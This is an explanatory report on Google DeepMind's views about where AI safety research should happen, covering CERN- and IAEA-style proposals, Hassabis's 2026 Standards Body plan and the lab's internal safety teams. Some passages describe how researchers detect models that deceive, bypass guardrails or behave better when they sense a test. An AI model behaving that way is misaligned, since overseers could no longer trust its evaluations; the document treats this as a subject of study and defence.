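# Google DeepMind on where AI safety research should happen and who should do it

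## What is the question, and who speaks for Google DeepMind?

AI safety research is technical work to make AI systems reliable, understandable and hard to misuse. Frontier labs, the companies that build the most capable general-purpose models, do a large share of it. Universities, non-profit groups and government institutes also do some, and some scientists and politicians want to add an international centre modelled on CERN, the European particle physics laboratory.

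Google DeepMind, Google's main AI laboratory, does most of its safety research in-house, but its co-founder Demis Hassabis has called since at least 2023 for an international research effort like CERN and an inspection body like the one that monitors nuclear material. Whether these positions conflict depends partly on the kind of safety work in question and partly on whether Hassabis is speaking for the company.

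### Where safety research can happen

Where researchers work largely determines how much access they have to a model. With the least access, they can send it questions and read the answers, as any customer can. With the most, they have the weights, the numbers that store what the model learned, and can trace what happens inside it or retrain it to see whether an unwanted behavior goes away. Where they work also affects how much computing power they have, who can pressure them, and who decides what they may publish.

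Frontier labs are strongest on access and computing power. In an essay on the CERN idea, Chatham House, the London international affairs institute, concedes that the best safety research may happen alongside frontier work in private companies, because people there understand the systems and can watch for risks as they arise. But the employer sells the product its researchers study and controls what they publish. Even when a company is open about its safety problems, outsiders will learn of them some time after its staff do.

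University researchers can generally publish what they like, but few have the computing power to train anything near the frontier. To study a model's internals, they mostly depend on models whose developers have released the weights. Government institutes such as the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) have public money and no product to sell. Companies have let some of them test models before release, though largely on terms that the companies agreed to.

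In theory, an international centre would be the most independent option. CERN's founding convention makes it an intergovernmental organisation with legal immunities and direct government funding, and Chatham House argues that this gives it better protection from political pressure than any national laboratory has. The weak point of a safety centre would be access, because it would probably not own the strongest models and would have to get them from companies, which have reasons to refuse. Designing some tests may require a copy of the model, and every copy is another chance for it to leak. Some research avoids the access problem, such as interpretability, the study of what goes on inside a model, which may not need the newest one.

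Governments could change these terms by law. Chatham House points out that aerospace companies have to share information to meet safety requirements. A similar duty on AI companies would make an outside centre far less dependent on their goodwill, but a research centre does not ordinarily have the power to impose one.

### Research, evaluation and authority

Calls for "international AI safety" often run together three jobs that need different people and different legal footing.

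One is research into how to make models safe. For example, many current models write out intermediate reasoning, a "chain of thought", before they answer. Safety researchers study how to monitor that text for signs of deception and how to keep it readable as models change. The results of such research can apply to many models, including future ones.

Evaluation means testing a particular model for dangerous capabilities or behaviour. For example, UK AISI evaluates a new model when it checks whether the model could help an unskilled person break into a computer network. The result may be out of date by the next version of the model.

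The US Food and Drug Administration has the authority to keep a drug off the American market. With an AI model, the company that built it initially decides whether to release it, and how far a government can overrule that decision varies by country.

The three jobs are connected, since good tests come from research and a regulator needs test results to act on. But an evaluator can find a danger without knowing how to remove it, and a research centre can publish an excellent method that no company is obliged to use. A company could also support one job and resist another without contradicting itself, for example by welcoming outside testing while keeping its research in-house.

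### The institutions that people cite as models

Four existing bodies come up again and again in this debate. They do very different things.

**CERN** is a research organization that European governments founded in 1954, after the physicist Niels Bohr and others lobbied for a joint laboratory. Its member states, now more than twenty, fund it. It mainly provides equipment that no single country could afford, above all the Large Hadron Collider, which more than 10,000 scientists and engineers spent a decade designing and building. Each member state has one vote on the governing council and sends two delegates, one representing the government and one representing the country's scientists. According to Chatham House, the council ordinarily decides by simple majority. CERN runs its own site and has no say over what physicists do elsewhere. The analogy with AI is weakest on equipment, because CERN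 owns the machine that everybody in its field wants to use, whereas in AI the companies own the equipment.

The **International Atomic Energy Agency** (IAEA), in Vienna, inspects nuclear material. Its member states fund its regular budget through compulsory contributions and add voluntary ones. A state that signs a safeguards agreement declares its nuclear material, and the agency's inspectors check the declaration with site visits, samples, seals and cameras. If they find discrepancies, the agency's board can report the state to the UN Security Council. The agency cannot punish anyone or shut a plant by itself, and its inspectors can work in a country only while the government lets them in. North Korea expelled them at the end of 2002 and announced its withdrawal from the Non-Proliferation Treaty within weeks. An "IAEA for AI" on the same lines could therefore evaluate projects and raise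 the alarm, but stopping a project would be up to somebody else.

Two UN bodies, the World Meteorological Organization and the UN Environment Programme, set up the **Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change** (IPCC) in 1988. It does no research of its own. Scientists, most of them unpaid by the panel, review the published literature and report what is known and how firmly. Governments then approve the summary for policymakers line by line. Voluntary contributions from governments cover most of the cost. The panel has no power over anybody, but it has influence because governments have endorsed its findings and cannot easily dispute them afterwards.

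**FINRA**, the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, is a private non-profit that polices US stockbrokers. Most of its money comes from fees on the firms it supervises, which invites the suspicion that it will go easy on them. Still, nearly every brokerage that deals with the American public has to belong to it. FINRA writes rules, sets qualifying exams, inspects and fines firms, and can expel a firm or bar an individual from the trade. A government agency, the Securities and Exchange Commission, approves its rules and can overturn its penalties. FINRA is the closest of the four to the mostly industry-funded body for testing frontier models that Hassabis proposed in July 2026.

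### Where "CERN for AI" came from

The Geneva Centre for Security Policy (GCSP) traces the idea of a "CERN for AI" to Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and frequent critic of the AI industry, who spoke at the AI for Good Global Summit in Geneva in June 2017. According to TelecomTV's *Reality check* (2017), Marcus pointed the audience to CERN, the nearby laboratory with thousands of researchers from over twenty countries, and said, "Maybe we need to have a model like that for AI". The phrase "CERN for AI" does not appear in that account, so it is less certain that the phrase also dates from the talk.

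Marcus wanted a CERN-like institution because he thought the field was stuck, not because of safety. He made the case that summer in a New York Times opinion piece, *Artificial Intelligence Is Stuck. Here’s How to Move It Forward*, which the newspaper Asharq Al-Awsat republished. He argued that academic labs were too small for a problem like machine reading, where each component could occupy a university group for a lifetime. Corporate labs had the resources but drifted towards narrow, profitable tasks such as placing advertisements. He thought a CERN-like mission to teach machines to read would avoid both problems and leave the result in public hands. He cited OpenAI, which then had about 50 staff, to show how small the existing open efforts were.

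The diagnosis of corporate labs has held up poorly, since companies went on to build the systems that Marcus doubted they would. The worry about ownership has held up better, and by the time of the Chatham House essay Marcus was among those who wanted a CERN-like body for safety research. Others have kept closer to the original aim of building better AI, so support for a "CERN for AI" does not by itself show whether someone wants it to study dangerous systems or build them. GCSP lists three purposes proposed under that name: training frontier models, building socially useful applications, and fundamental research, including on safety. It notes that proponents also disagree on whether they want a single site, a network or just a shared fund.

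### Google DeepMind and its change of leadership

Demis Hassabis, Shane Legg and Mustafa Suleyman founded DeepMind in 2010, and Google bought it in early 2014. In *From academia to industry*, a talk on the company's early history, Legg says the founders aimed to combine machine learning with neuroscience to create artificial agents with general intelligence. That goal is now usually called artificial general intelligence, or AGI, which Hassabis takes to mean a system with all the cognitive capabilities of the human brain. In April 2023 Google merged DeepMind with its other big AI research group, Google Brain, and Hassabis ran the combined unit as chief executive. At the same time, Google DeepMind (2023) announced a scientific board to oversee the unit's research, led by Koray Kavukcuoglu, a long-serving DeepMind researcher.

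That ended on 5 August 2026, when Pichai and Hassabis (2026), in *The next chapter of our AI momentum*, told staff that Hassabis would become chair of Google DeepMind and chief scientist of Alphabet, Google's parent company. He would also continue to lead Isomorphic Labs, Alphabet's drug discovery company. Hassabis wrote that he was handing over his day-to-day responsibilities to focus on "the big picture". Kavukcuoglu took over as senior vice president, in charge of the Gemini models, frontier research and the Gemini app. Nolan (2026), in *Demis Hassabis steps down from Google DeepMind CEO role*, reported that Kavukcuoglu answers to Sundar Pichai, the head of Google and Alphabet, and did not inherit the title of chief executive. The company was under commercial pressure at the time. Its next flagship model was months late, and several senior researchers had left, some for rival labs.

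Hassabis still advises on models and research. But an organisation that Kavukcuoglu runs under Pichai now makes the decisions that affect where safety research happens, such as how many people work on it, what they may publish and which outsiders may see a model. In their messages, neither Pichai nor Hassabis mentions safety research or says who is responsible for it.

Kavukcuoglu seems to have said very little in public about where AI safety research should happen or who should do it. In a memo to staff, which Axios quoted in *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis is stepping aside*, he wrote that "our mission to build AI responsibly to benefit humanity does not change". He then named delivering the Gemini roadmap as his primary focus and called for "absolute intention and velocity". Google's summary of a company podcast with him lists frontier models, coding agents and building AGI as the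 subjects. A new head with a late product to ship will talk about the product, so this doesn't show that he is indifferent. There is no public sign that he either shares or opposes Hassabis's interest in a CERN or an IAEA for AI.

### Whose view is it?

Hassabis's statements therefore need to be dated. He ran the laboratory until August 2026 and could have acted on what he said, but since then he has been an influential chair who can try to persuade the people in charge. Even his earlier statements were mostly remarks in interviews and on stage, which commit the company to much less than a published policy or a signed agreement.

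Google itself makes a similar distinction. In September 2026 it launched the DeepMind Institute, a forum for essays on the effects of AGI. Legg is its managing editor and leads it with Hassabis and the Google executive James Manyika. Curi (2026), in *Google, DeepMind launch institute to explore AGI*, quotes their warning that people at Google, at Google DeepMind and in the wider research community "will not always agree". The institute has republished the proposal for a testing body that Hassabis posted on X in July, while he was still chief executive. The site carries a disclaimer that all its essays, including his, "should not be read as Google's official view".

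The same caution applies to other senior staff. In September Legg told the Financial Times that AI capabilities must not run ahead of safety, and that a rival's suggestion of slowing the release of frontier models was worth considering, according to 凤凰网's *DeepMind联合创始人警告：AI能力不能跑在安全前面* (2026), a Chinese summary of the interview. He is a co-founder and the company's chief AGI scientist, so his remarks carry weight as evidence of what its leaders think, but they did not commit Google DeepMind to slowing anything down.

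Hassabis told Axios in May 2026 that some of his recent terms had been "a little bit provocative", partly because he wanted governments, economists and the public to prepare with more urgency (*DeepMind CEO*, 2026). A comparison with CERN that he makes on stage may have the same purpose, and it is weaker evidence of the institution he has in mind than a written proposal.

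## What has Demis Hassabis asked for?

In 2023 Hassabis wanted the world to work in stages towards an international centre for safety research and a body that audits AI projects. In July 2026 he wrote a plan for a single American organisation that would test models and leave safety research to the companies.

### From a CERN for safety to a CERN for AGI

In October 2023, a week before the UK hosted a summit on AI safety, Hassabis told the Guardian that the world must not delay on AI as it had on climate change. Milmo (2023), in *Treat risks of AI as seriously as climate crisis*, reported that he thought oversight could start with a body like the IPCC. In the rest of his remarks, reprinted by the news site OODA Loop, Hassabis called this first step a "scientific and research agreement with reports" and said he would eventually like "an equivalent of a Cern for AI safety" that does research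 internationally. After that, he said, there might one day be an equivalent of the IAEA, "which actually audits these things".

This CERN would study safety, much like the AI Safety Project that a paper led by Google DeepMind staff described the same year. Companies could go on building and competing as before. The auditor is the only one of these bodies that might restrict a company, and Hassabis put it last and was vaguest about it.

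In February 2025, Hassabis shared a stage with Dario Amodei, chief executive of the rival lab Anthropic, at the AI Action Summit in Paris. According to the transcript in Gee (2026), *Letters #314/315*, he now hoped for a "CERN for AGI" to work on "the last few steps towards building the first AGIs", and an equivalent of the IAEA to monitor projects. He said "something like the UN" would ideally govern all this, but geopolitics made that look barely possible.

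NDTV's *Google DeepMind CEO On What Keeps Him Up At Night* (2025) has a fuller version from the same month. Hassabis probably said it on another occasion, because the wording differs considerably from the Paris transcript. He advocated "a kind of CERN for AGI", a research collaboration "on the frontiers of AGI development" that would aim to keep the work safe. He would pair it with an institute like the IAEA "to monitor unsafe projects and sort of deal with those", and both would sit under a body of many countries, "a technical UN". Asking the inspectors to "deal with" unsafe projects goes beyond the IAEA's powers.

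A centre that studies safety would be a very different institution from one that builds AGI. A safety centre could start with a modest budget and with models that companies lend it or have already released. A centre that builds AGI would need computing power on the scale of the largest companies, many of their best researchers and probably their models. It would make little sense unless those companies stopped racing to build AGI first, and its members would have to decide who may use the AGI they built. Google could support a safety centre by giving it some money and some access to its models, but joining a CERN for AGI would mean giving up sole control of the technology it is competing to build.

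Hassabis may not see a sharp line between safety research and building AGI. If AGI's dangerous properties show up only while people are building it, the two kinds of work belong in the same place. In the NDTV version, safety is the reason for the collaboration and building AGI is its work. Others use the CERN label similarly, including Brundage, who describes pooling the resources of many countries and companies in a single civilian AI project in *My recent lecture at Berkeley*. But a government that agreed to fund "a CERN for AI" based on the 2023 interview would have agreed to a much smaller project than the one Hassabis described in 2025.

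### A pause, if everybody else agrees

Hassabis already doubted that governments would cooperate. During the Paris summit he said that rules on AI work only when most nations agree to them, and cited climate policy as a bad sign, according to Axios' *Google's Hassabis warns of AI race's hazards* (2025). In April he told Perrigo (2025), of TIME, that cooperation between countries, companies and researchers in "the final steps of AGI" kept him up at night. He did not mention CERN or the IAEA in that interview. In June, at the South by Southwest festival in London, he said that some form of international cooperation was essential but "looking quite difficult in today's geopolitical context", as The Star's *Google Deepmind CEO says global AI cooperation ‘difficult’* (2025) reported.

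On 20 January 2026, at the World Economic Forum in Davos, Emily Chang of Bloomberg asked Demis Hassabis whether he would advocate a pause in developing bigger models, so that regulation and society could catch up, if all the other big AI companies were willing to stop. "I think so," he said. He added that he had always dreamed that the field would collaborate as AGI came close. In an "international CERN equivalent for AI", the best minds would "do the final steps in a very rigorous scientific way", and philosophers, social scientists and economists would help work out what people want from the technology. *Hassabis on the future of AI* (2026), a post on the blog New Savanna, reprints the exchange from the writer Robert Wright's newsletter.

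This is again a proposal for a centre that builds AGI, with a wider group of people involved. By the spring of 2026 Hassabis was describing it partly with regret, as the way AGI would ideally have been built.

Hassabis said that even a pause by the whole West would be "no use unless the whole world agrees", if only on minimum standards. Wright observed that this was easy to say because nobody expected the other players to agree any time soon. That is fair, but a chief executive who says this in public gives his rivals and staff something to hold him to.

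Hassabis also said, on a stage he shared with Amodei that week, that a "slightly slower pace" might be good so that society could get this right, but that it would require coordination. The moderator called a CERN-like organisation "a million years from where we are in the real world". Amodei expected AGI sooner than Hassabis did. He also wanted more time, but thought an enforceable deal with China would be very hard to get. He proposed that advanced chips not be sold to China, which he said would leave the race between him and Hassabis, and he was confident that the two of them could work that out. At the end, Hassabis repeated that slower progress would be better for the world, and the moderator replied that he and Amodei could do something about that.

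### Would a CERN distract from an IAEA?

One argument against the CERN idea is that it takes attention from auditors, who matter more. Governments like to fund research centres, which bring jobs and prestige without constraining anyone, but they are less keen on auditors. In 2023 Hassabis placed auditors after AI equivalents of the IPCC and CERN, which may be too late if AGI is only a few years away. A joint project to build AGI would need auditors from the start so that its members could tell whether anyone outside it was racing ahead.

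His 2025 version largely meets this objection because it pairs a research body with an inspection agency. There is also a case for doing some research first, because nobody can yet measure how dangerous an AI model is as dependably as nuclear inspectors, who know how much material makes a bomb, can measure that material. The two bodies could still proceed separately. The paper *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) treats an inspection agency and a US-led partnership for developing AI as distinct institutions.

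*The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) points out three problems with an IAEA for AI: international agreements on dual-use technology are hard to enforce when relations between states are tense, AI moves faster than diplomacy, and industry could capture the regulator. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025), a literature review, finds considerable scepticism about the idea and raises the possibility of a patchwork of overlapping institutions instead. Hassabis's next proposal would have been one part of such a patchwork.

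### The Standards Body

In *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age* (14 July 2026), Hassabis proposed that the United States set up a Standards Body for frontier models. He had spent months briefing the Trump administration, other lab leaders and European officials, according to Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog* (2026). Events in June had helped his case. The government used an export-control order to freeze Anthropic's most powerful models overnight, and the company negotiated for two and a half weeks, with no established procedure, to get them released. Hassabis called this "a bit of a wake-up call".

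Hassabis would model the new body on FINRA, the private regulator of US stockbrokers. The federal government would oversee it, and industry would probably provide most of the money, because top technical staff and large-scale testing are expensive. In the essay, he proposes a board that "includes" independent technical experts and representatives of open-source developers. In the Axios interview, he went further and described a board with an independent majority, including winners of the Turing Award, computing's highest prize.

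The body would first choose a set of benchmarks. Any model that scored above certain thresholds would be "Frontier-class", whatever its country of origin and whether or not its developer released the weights. Models below the thresholds, for instance those from startups or universities, would be exempt. Measuring what a model can do, instead of how much computing power went into it, would help catch powerful models trained cheaply. But Hassabis also wants to update the benchmarks as capabilities advance. If the thresholds rise with the best models, last year's frontier model could become exempt while remaining just as dangerous.

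Labs would then share their models voluntarily "up to 30 days before release". Kahn (2026), in *A FINRA for AI?*, gives this as "at least 30 days", which would be stricter. Under Hassabis's wording, a lab could apparently comply by sharing its model a week before launch, which is little time to find out whether the model can help design a pathogen.

The tests would cover cybersecurity, biological threats and other high-risk areas. Federal agencies and the US national laboratories would help with the tests related to national security. For models that act on their own, testers could look for deception and attempts to bypass safety guardrails. They would also check practices such as watermarking AI-generated images and keeping the model's reasoning in text that people can read. The body would revise its tests perhaps every quarter and drop those that had become too easy.

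At first it would write these tests in consultation with the labs, which would therefore know a good deal about them in advance. Later it should have the skill to write its own "held-out" tests, which the labs never see and so cannot train their models to pass.

Once the procedure had proved "effective and robust", passing it could become mandatory for any frontier model deployed in the US market. Labs would also work with the body to address critical vulnerabilities found after release. If the situation became serious enough, the body could coordinate a slowdown in development among the labs. This might help even companies that want to slow down, since competitors who privately agree to do so risk an antitrust case. Hassabis does not say who would decide that a slowdown was necessary, or what would happen to a lab that refused.

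The Standards Body would evaluate models from the first day and might later gain authority over their release, but it would not take over safety research. Hassabis asks frontier labs to provide "sufficient resourcing for safety and security research". He lists this among the good practices they would be "encouraged to adopt", along with vetting key staff and publishing technical descriptions of their models. He does not specify a minimum level of resourcing or propose a shared laboratory. His essay does not mention CERN or the IAEA, but he hopes the American scheme will lead to shared international standards.

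### Can a regulator be strict with the companies that pay for it?

Many of the companies concerned liked the plan. Kahn reports that Satya Nadella of Microsoft supported it, Sam Altman of OpenAI called it "thoughtful", and Elon Musk thought it a good starting point. Critics attacked the comparison with FINRA, whose record is open to criticism. Senator Elizabeth Warren has repeatedly accused FINRA of serving brokerages ahead of investors. Its former head of enforcement, Brad Bennett, has said that its fines are too low and that some large firms find it cheaper to pay occasional fines than to comply. In the first year that FINRA could label high-risk firms "restricted", it labelled none, according to SLCG Economic Consulting, which counted at least 13 that deserved it.

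An AI version of FINRA could be even weaker. FINRA collects fees from more than 3,000 firms, so it can risk annoying one of them. A Standards Body might depend on half a dozen labs, each of which would know that it was paying a large share of the budget. An independent board majority and legally compulsory fees would help, but the essay commits to neither.

Some of its defenders accept part of this criticism. *Google DeepMind執行長呼籲成立AI標準機構 加強監管前沿技術* (葉, 2026), a Taiwanese report on the reaction, cites a strategist at the firm Tribeca Softtech who expects member companies to dominate the working groups but still prefers quick, imperfect standards to slow, perfect ones. The chief information officer of Acceligence suggests the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations as a better precedent. The US nuclear industry created the institute after the 1979 Three Mile Island accident, and it sends experts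 from other plants to review each plant. Operators take it seriously because another accident anywhere could hurt all of them, and AI companies could come to feel the same way. But a federal regulator that can shut down reactors backs the institute, and frontier AI has no close equivalent.

### Amodei's alternative

Amodei wants that kind of regulator. In a proposal from the same summer, he called for a federal agency like the Federal Aviation Administration, which decides whether an aircraft may fly. From its first day, the agency could block a model's release, according to Axios' comparison of the lab leaders' plans, *AI godfathers converge on regulations*. Altman proposed a US-led "IAEA for AI" that would certify countries and companies and use access to frontier models and markets to make them comply. All three wanted outside testing before release and wanted the United States to set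 the terms. They disagreed mostly about whether the government should have the last word.

The weakness of a voluntary scheme is that a lab can decline to take part, or release a model that fails a test. Kahn quotes the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, who saw the pragmatic case for starting this way but said "we absolutely need a clear and precise roadmap" to a compulsory scheme. Bengio also wanted independent audits of whether companies had met the standards. The essay has no such roadmap. Hassabis says formalisation "could quickly follow", but he gives no date and no test for when the procedure is good enough.

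The politics of the time favoured Hassabis's scheme. The Trump administration had repeatedly rejected anything like a licence for AI models, and David Sacks, its former AI adviser and usually an opponent of regulation, preferred a self-regulatory body to direct government control. A private body could also hire at industry salaries and change its tests without waiting for new rules. The June freeze supports both sides to some extent, because it showed that the government could already stop a release, and also how arbitrary that power is without agreed tests. A body that starts as Hassabis proposes and then hands its results to an agency with the powers Amodei proposes would combine the two plans, but only Congress could give the agency those powers securely.

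### Why would China accept an American test?

ITPro's *Google DeepMind boss Demis Hassabis issues call to action on AI safety* questioned why technological rivals would heed an American standards body, especially China, which has been promoting its own World AI Cooperation Organization. Allies may hesitate too. An analyst at Greyhound Research, whom 葉 cites, noted that Brussels, London and Beijing already had their own arrangements. He worried that US-led testing would favour intelligence and industrial policy over issues like privacy and reliability.

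Hassabis's answer is that if a pass becomes compulsory, a Chinese company that wants US customers will need one too. Kahn compares this with medicines, where many countries' regulators rely on the decisions of the US Food and Drug Administration. But Kahn also points out that a government building a model for its own military does not care about American customers. Market access also gives little leverage over a developer that publishes its weights for anyone to download. Hassabis told Axios that within 18 months, open-source models beyond any government's control could have dangerous cyber, biological and nuclear capabilities. The Standards Body would do little about those models unless other countries adopted similar rules, so Hassabis would still need the international agreement that he has found hard to get.

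### What had come of it by December 2026

Hassabis wanted the body running "before year-end". That seemed possible in July. According to Kahn, Bloomberg reported that the White House was reviewing a plan, which Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had helped develop, for such an organisation to be overseen by the Securities and Exchange Commission. No Standards Body appears to have been created by early December.

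The administration took a looser approach. On 29 September, several AI companies signed a set of voluntary commitments with President Trump, called the White House Accord on Super Intelligence ("Super Intelligence" is the administration's name for all AI). The White House announced on 3 December that Google, Anthropic, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December, and that minimum standards for internal controls were due by 31 January 2027 (Reuters, 2026, *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*). Each company hires its own auditors under the Accord, whereas Hassabis's essay encourages third-party auditors to help a central body that sets the tests.

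The idea of a slowdown gained more support than the institution meant to coordinate it. *AI leaders beg* (Axios, 2026) reports that Hassabis, Altman and Musk backed Amodei when he called for a slowdown in September. This came closer to testing what Hassabis had said at Davos, since several of his main competitors now said they were willing. By then, though, he was chair of Google DeepMind and no longer ran it, and the support of a few American executives fell far short of the worldwide agreement he had called necessary.

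In November, Amodei proposed legislation in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that would include compulsory risk assessments and outside testing and let the government block risky training, though he opposed a general pause. Congress was also leaning towards a government regulator. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Transformer, 2026) describes three proposals that would each place a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models. None had become law by 4 December.

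## Why does Google DeepMind keep safety research inside the company?

The Standards Body would leave safety research with the frontier labs, but Hassabis's essay does not explain why. Three years earlier, *International Institutions for Advanced AI* (Ho, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) considered four bodies that governments might create, including the AI Safety Project, a CERN-like institution for safety research. Three of the paper's eleven authors worked at Google DeepMind, and the others included Yoshua Bengio and Miles Brundage, who was then at OpenAI. As a research paper, it does not commit Google DeepMind to anything.

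### The case against an outside centre

The AI Safety Project would have a lot of computing power and its own engineers. It would recruit leading experts in AI and AI safety, and it would get models through agreements with the companies that build them. The authors thought that the Project, unlike CERN, need not belong to governments, because much of the expertise is in companies and civil society. They expected the US and UK governments, the labs and civil society groups to start it, and other countries to join later.

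They saw a good economic case for an international safety research centre. Safety research benefits everybody, including those who do not pay for it, so the world probably does too little of it. A well-equipped centre might also attract scientists who would otherwise work on something else.

One of their two objections is that the Project could pull safety research away from the labs. Chatham House also sees the labs' closeness to the systems as an advantage. A lab also needs its own experts when it decides how to train a model or whether to release it. Safety researchers are scarce, so a centre that hired the best of them might take them from where they do the most good.

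The argument depends heavily on that scarcity. If the Project drew in newcomers, as Ho and colleagues hoped, the labs would lose fewer people. A lab's need for safety researchers also doesn't justify leaving everyone else without them. Ho and colleagues suggest giving lab researchers dual appointments or advisory roles at the Project. Google DeepMind already has a similar arrangement with a university. Anca Dragan, who leads its AI safety and alignment organisation, took the job while still spending time at the University of California, Berkeley, where she ran a safety lab, according to Sumability's *DeepMind Forms New AI Safety Group to Address Harms Like Bias*. But someone with two jobs still owes the company confidentiality and may be unable to tell colleagues at the Project what they most need to know.

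The other objection is that researchers at the Project, given enough access to a model, could copy its weights, train an imitation on its answers, or learn how to build a similar model themselves. Labs might therefore refuse access, to protect their business or to keep a dangerous model from spreading. The authors propose restricting membership, dividing up sensitive information, controlling what each researcher can do with a model, and reviewing the work internally.

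These risks are real, but a lab that makes this objection is partly predicting its own behaviour. Google DeepMind alone cannot make an outside centre work, because the centre would also want models from its rivals. But it could say what access it would give if its rivals gave the same, which would show how much of the problem is security and how much is commercial reluctance.

Ho and colleagues left open whether the Project would be the best way to make progress on safety. In *Exploring institutions for global AI governance*, a summary on the company's website, Ho (2023) wrote that it would be important to consider which parts of safety research suit collaborations and which suit individual companies.

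### How much access does the research need?

Ho and colleagues think outsiders with ordinary query access to a model can effectively develop evaluations and methods for red-teaming, which means deliberately trying to make a model misbehave. For example, researchers who suspect that a model behaves better when it can detect that it is being tested can give it the same task twice, once in an obvious test and once in what looks like real work, and compare the results.

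To find out why the behaviour changes, the researchers might look inside the model for a pattern of activity that appears only during tests, then suppress it and see what the model does. This is interpretability research, and it requires access to the model's weights. The paper notes that this research may not require the latest model, which is the one a company most wants to protect.

Two further steps are harder for outsiders. To find the stage of training that caused the problem, researchers need earlier versions of the model, details of the training data and enough computing power to repeat part of the training. To check whether the model misbehaves with real customers, they need records of customers' conversations, which a company has good privacy reasons not to share. An outside centre could therefore do a lot of the work on this problem, but the company would have to do some of it,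 including fixing its own model.

Since 2023, open-weight models, which anyone can download, have changed which safety research has to happen inside a company. Meta released Llama 2 a week after the paper was published, and much stronger models followed. Perrigo (2025), in *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis on AGI and AI in the Military*, quotes Hassabis calling open models such as DeepSeek and Llama "maybe not quite as good as the absolute top proprietary models" but "pretty good". By August 2026, some open-source Chinese models were outperforming Google's own, according to Nolan (2026), in *How stalled models, missed deadlines, and staff burnout led to the unraveling*. Google has since released Gemini 4, and the best open models are some months behind the frontier.

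A centre with enough computing power could now do interpretability and retraining experiments on strong models without any company's permission. But it could not use those models to find out whether Gemini has a particular flaw, or to study a danger that appears only in the newest systems. The access objection is therefore weaker than in 2023 for research on general methods, but still strong for research on a company's latest model.

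### The teams and their research plan

In April 2024, Google moved the Responsible AI teams in its research division into Google DeepMind "to be closer to where the models are built and scaled", according to Google's *Building for our AI future*.

Google DeepMind had set up Dragan's organisation earlier that year by combining existing safety teams with new specialists, including a new team for AGI safety. Google would not say how many people it planned to hire, according to a news report reproduced on cur.at. Rohin Shah leads the work on AGI safety and alignment, which means getting AI systems to pursue the goals their developers intend.

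In April 2025 Shah and 29 colleagues published a long research plan, *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*. They divide the risks into four kinds:

- **Misuse:** a person uses the system to do harm.
- **Misalignment:** the system knowingly does something its developers would not want.
- **Mistakes:** the system causes harm without realising it.
- **Structural risks:** harm comes from many people and systems interacting, with no single one at fault.

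The plan concentrates on misuse and misalignment. The company would try to prevent misuse by testing models for dangerous capabilities, restricting who can use those capabilities, watching for abuse and protecting the weights from theft. It would address misalignment first through training. People cannot reliably judge answers beyond their expertise, so other AI systems would help them find flaws, a method called amplified oversight. The company would also limit the model's permissions and monitor its actions in case the training failed.

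Only Google DeepMind can build amplified oversight into Gemini's training, although outsiders can study the method on any capable model. Only those who run a model can restrict what it does in their systems. The plan also assumes that AI will improve without very large sudden jumps, so researchers can learn about future systems from current ones. This makes working with the newest models more valuable.

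*Rohin Shah on AGI safety* quotes Shah as saying that his team often looks "somewhere between three months and five years" ahead and does not aim to solve the alignment of superintelligent AI before doing anything else. A company can use that kind of research in its next model. An outside centre would better suit work that is not aimed at a product, or research that might show that companies should not build a certain kind of system at all.

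Another argument for keeping safety research in-house is that time may be short. According to *Google DeepMind launches the DeepMind Institute* (Constantin, 2026), the institute acknowledges in its launch essay that current systems still fail at some basic tasks but adds that "we expect those gaps to be closed soon". If that is right, the first AGI might arrive while governments are still negotiating the rules of an international centre, and the teams already inside the labs would have to deal with it.

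### Who can stop a launch?

Research makes a company safer only if somebody acts on it. Google DeepMind does this mainly through its Frontier Safety Framework, first published in May 2024 and revised since. The framework defines "critical capability levels" in areas such as biological weapons and cyberattacks. A model that reaches one of these levels could cause severe harm unless the company added protections. The company tests its models for early signs that they are approaching a level, and responds with tighter security for the model weights and safeguards against misuse.

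Helen King, Google DeepMind's vice president of responsibility, said in Axios' *Google bets that AI can stop bioweapons* (2026) that if a model were reaching a critical level and the company lacked the right protections, "then we would not be launching". She said this had not yet happened. It is a clear promise, but the company chooses the levels and decides whether its protections are good enough.

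When the company published the research plan, it also described two internal councils. Legg led an AGI Safety Council, which analysed risks and recommended precautions. King and the chief operating officer, Lila Ibrahim, chaired a Responsibility and Safety Council, which checked research and projects against Google's AI Principles. Google's *AI responsibility update 2026* (2026) adds that experts review models and products before launch. The council members and these experts all work for the company that wants to release the model.

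In September 2026, Google moved some of its responsibility staff further from the models. DIGITIMES's *Google moves AI safety team into global affairs in DeepMind overhaul* (2026) reported that about 90 people would transfer from Google DeepMind to the part of Google that handles lobbying and public policy. Staff feared the team would lose independence and find it harder to spot risks in new models. Blueprint for Free Speech's *Google shakeup sparks fears over AI safety* also mentions concern about losing access.

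Dragan and Shah seem to have stayed, since 凤凰网 still described them as DeepMind researchers in mid-September. So the move does not show that Google has given up on in-house safety research, but it is hard to reconcile with the reason Google gave in 2024 for bringing responsibility teams closer. If distance from the models is a serious drawback for an outside centre, Google should also worry when its own staff move away from them.

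### How independent is the lab from Google?

When Google bought DeepMind in 2014, the founders got Google to agree to set up an ethics board and not to use their technology for military purposes. Google never said publicly who sat on the board.

The founders then spent years trying, unsuccessfully, to loosen Google's control. The Wall Street Journal reported in 2021 that they had considered a legal structure used by non-profit groups, because they thought no single company should control very powerful AI. The Verge's article on the report, *DeepMind reportedly lost a yearslong bid to win more independence from Google*, notes that Google was covering the lab's large losses and wanted to make money from its research. The founders' reasoning resembles the case for a CERN for AGI, and it suggests that Hassabis was interested in shared control before he commented publicly on CERN.

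Google DeepMind became still less separate from Google when Hassabis stepped down in August 2026. Three engineers told Nolan that the lab was losing some of its independence because it no longer had its own chief executive. A Google spokesperson replied that the lab would keep separate leadership and research autonomy under Kavukcuoglu.

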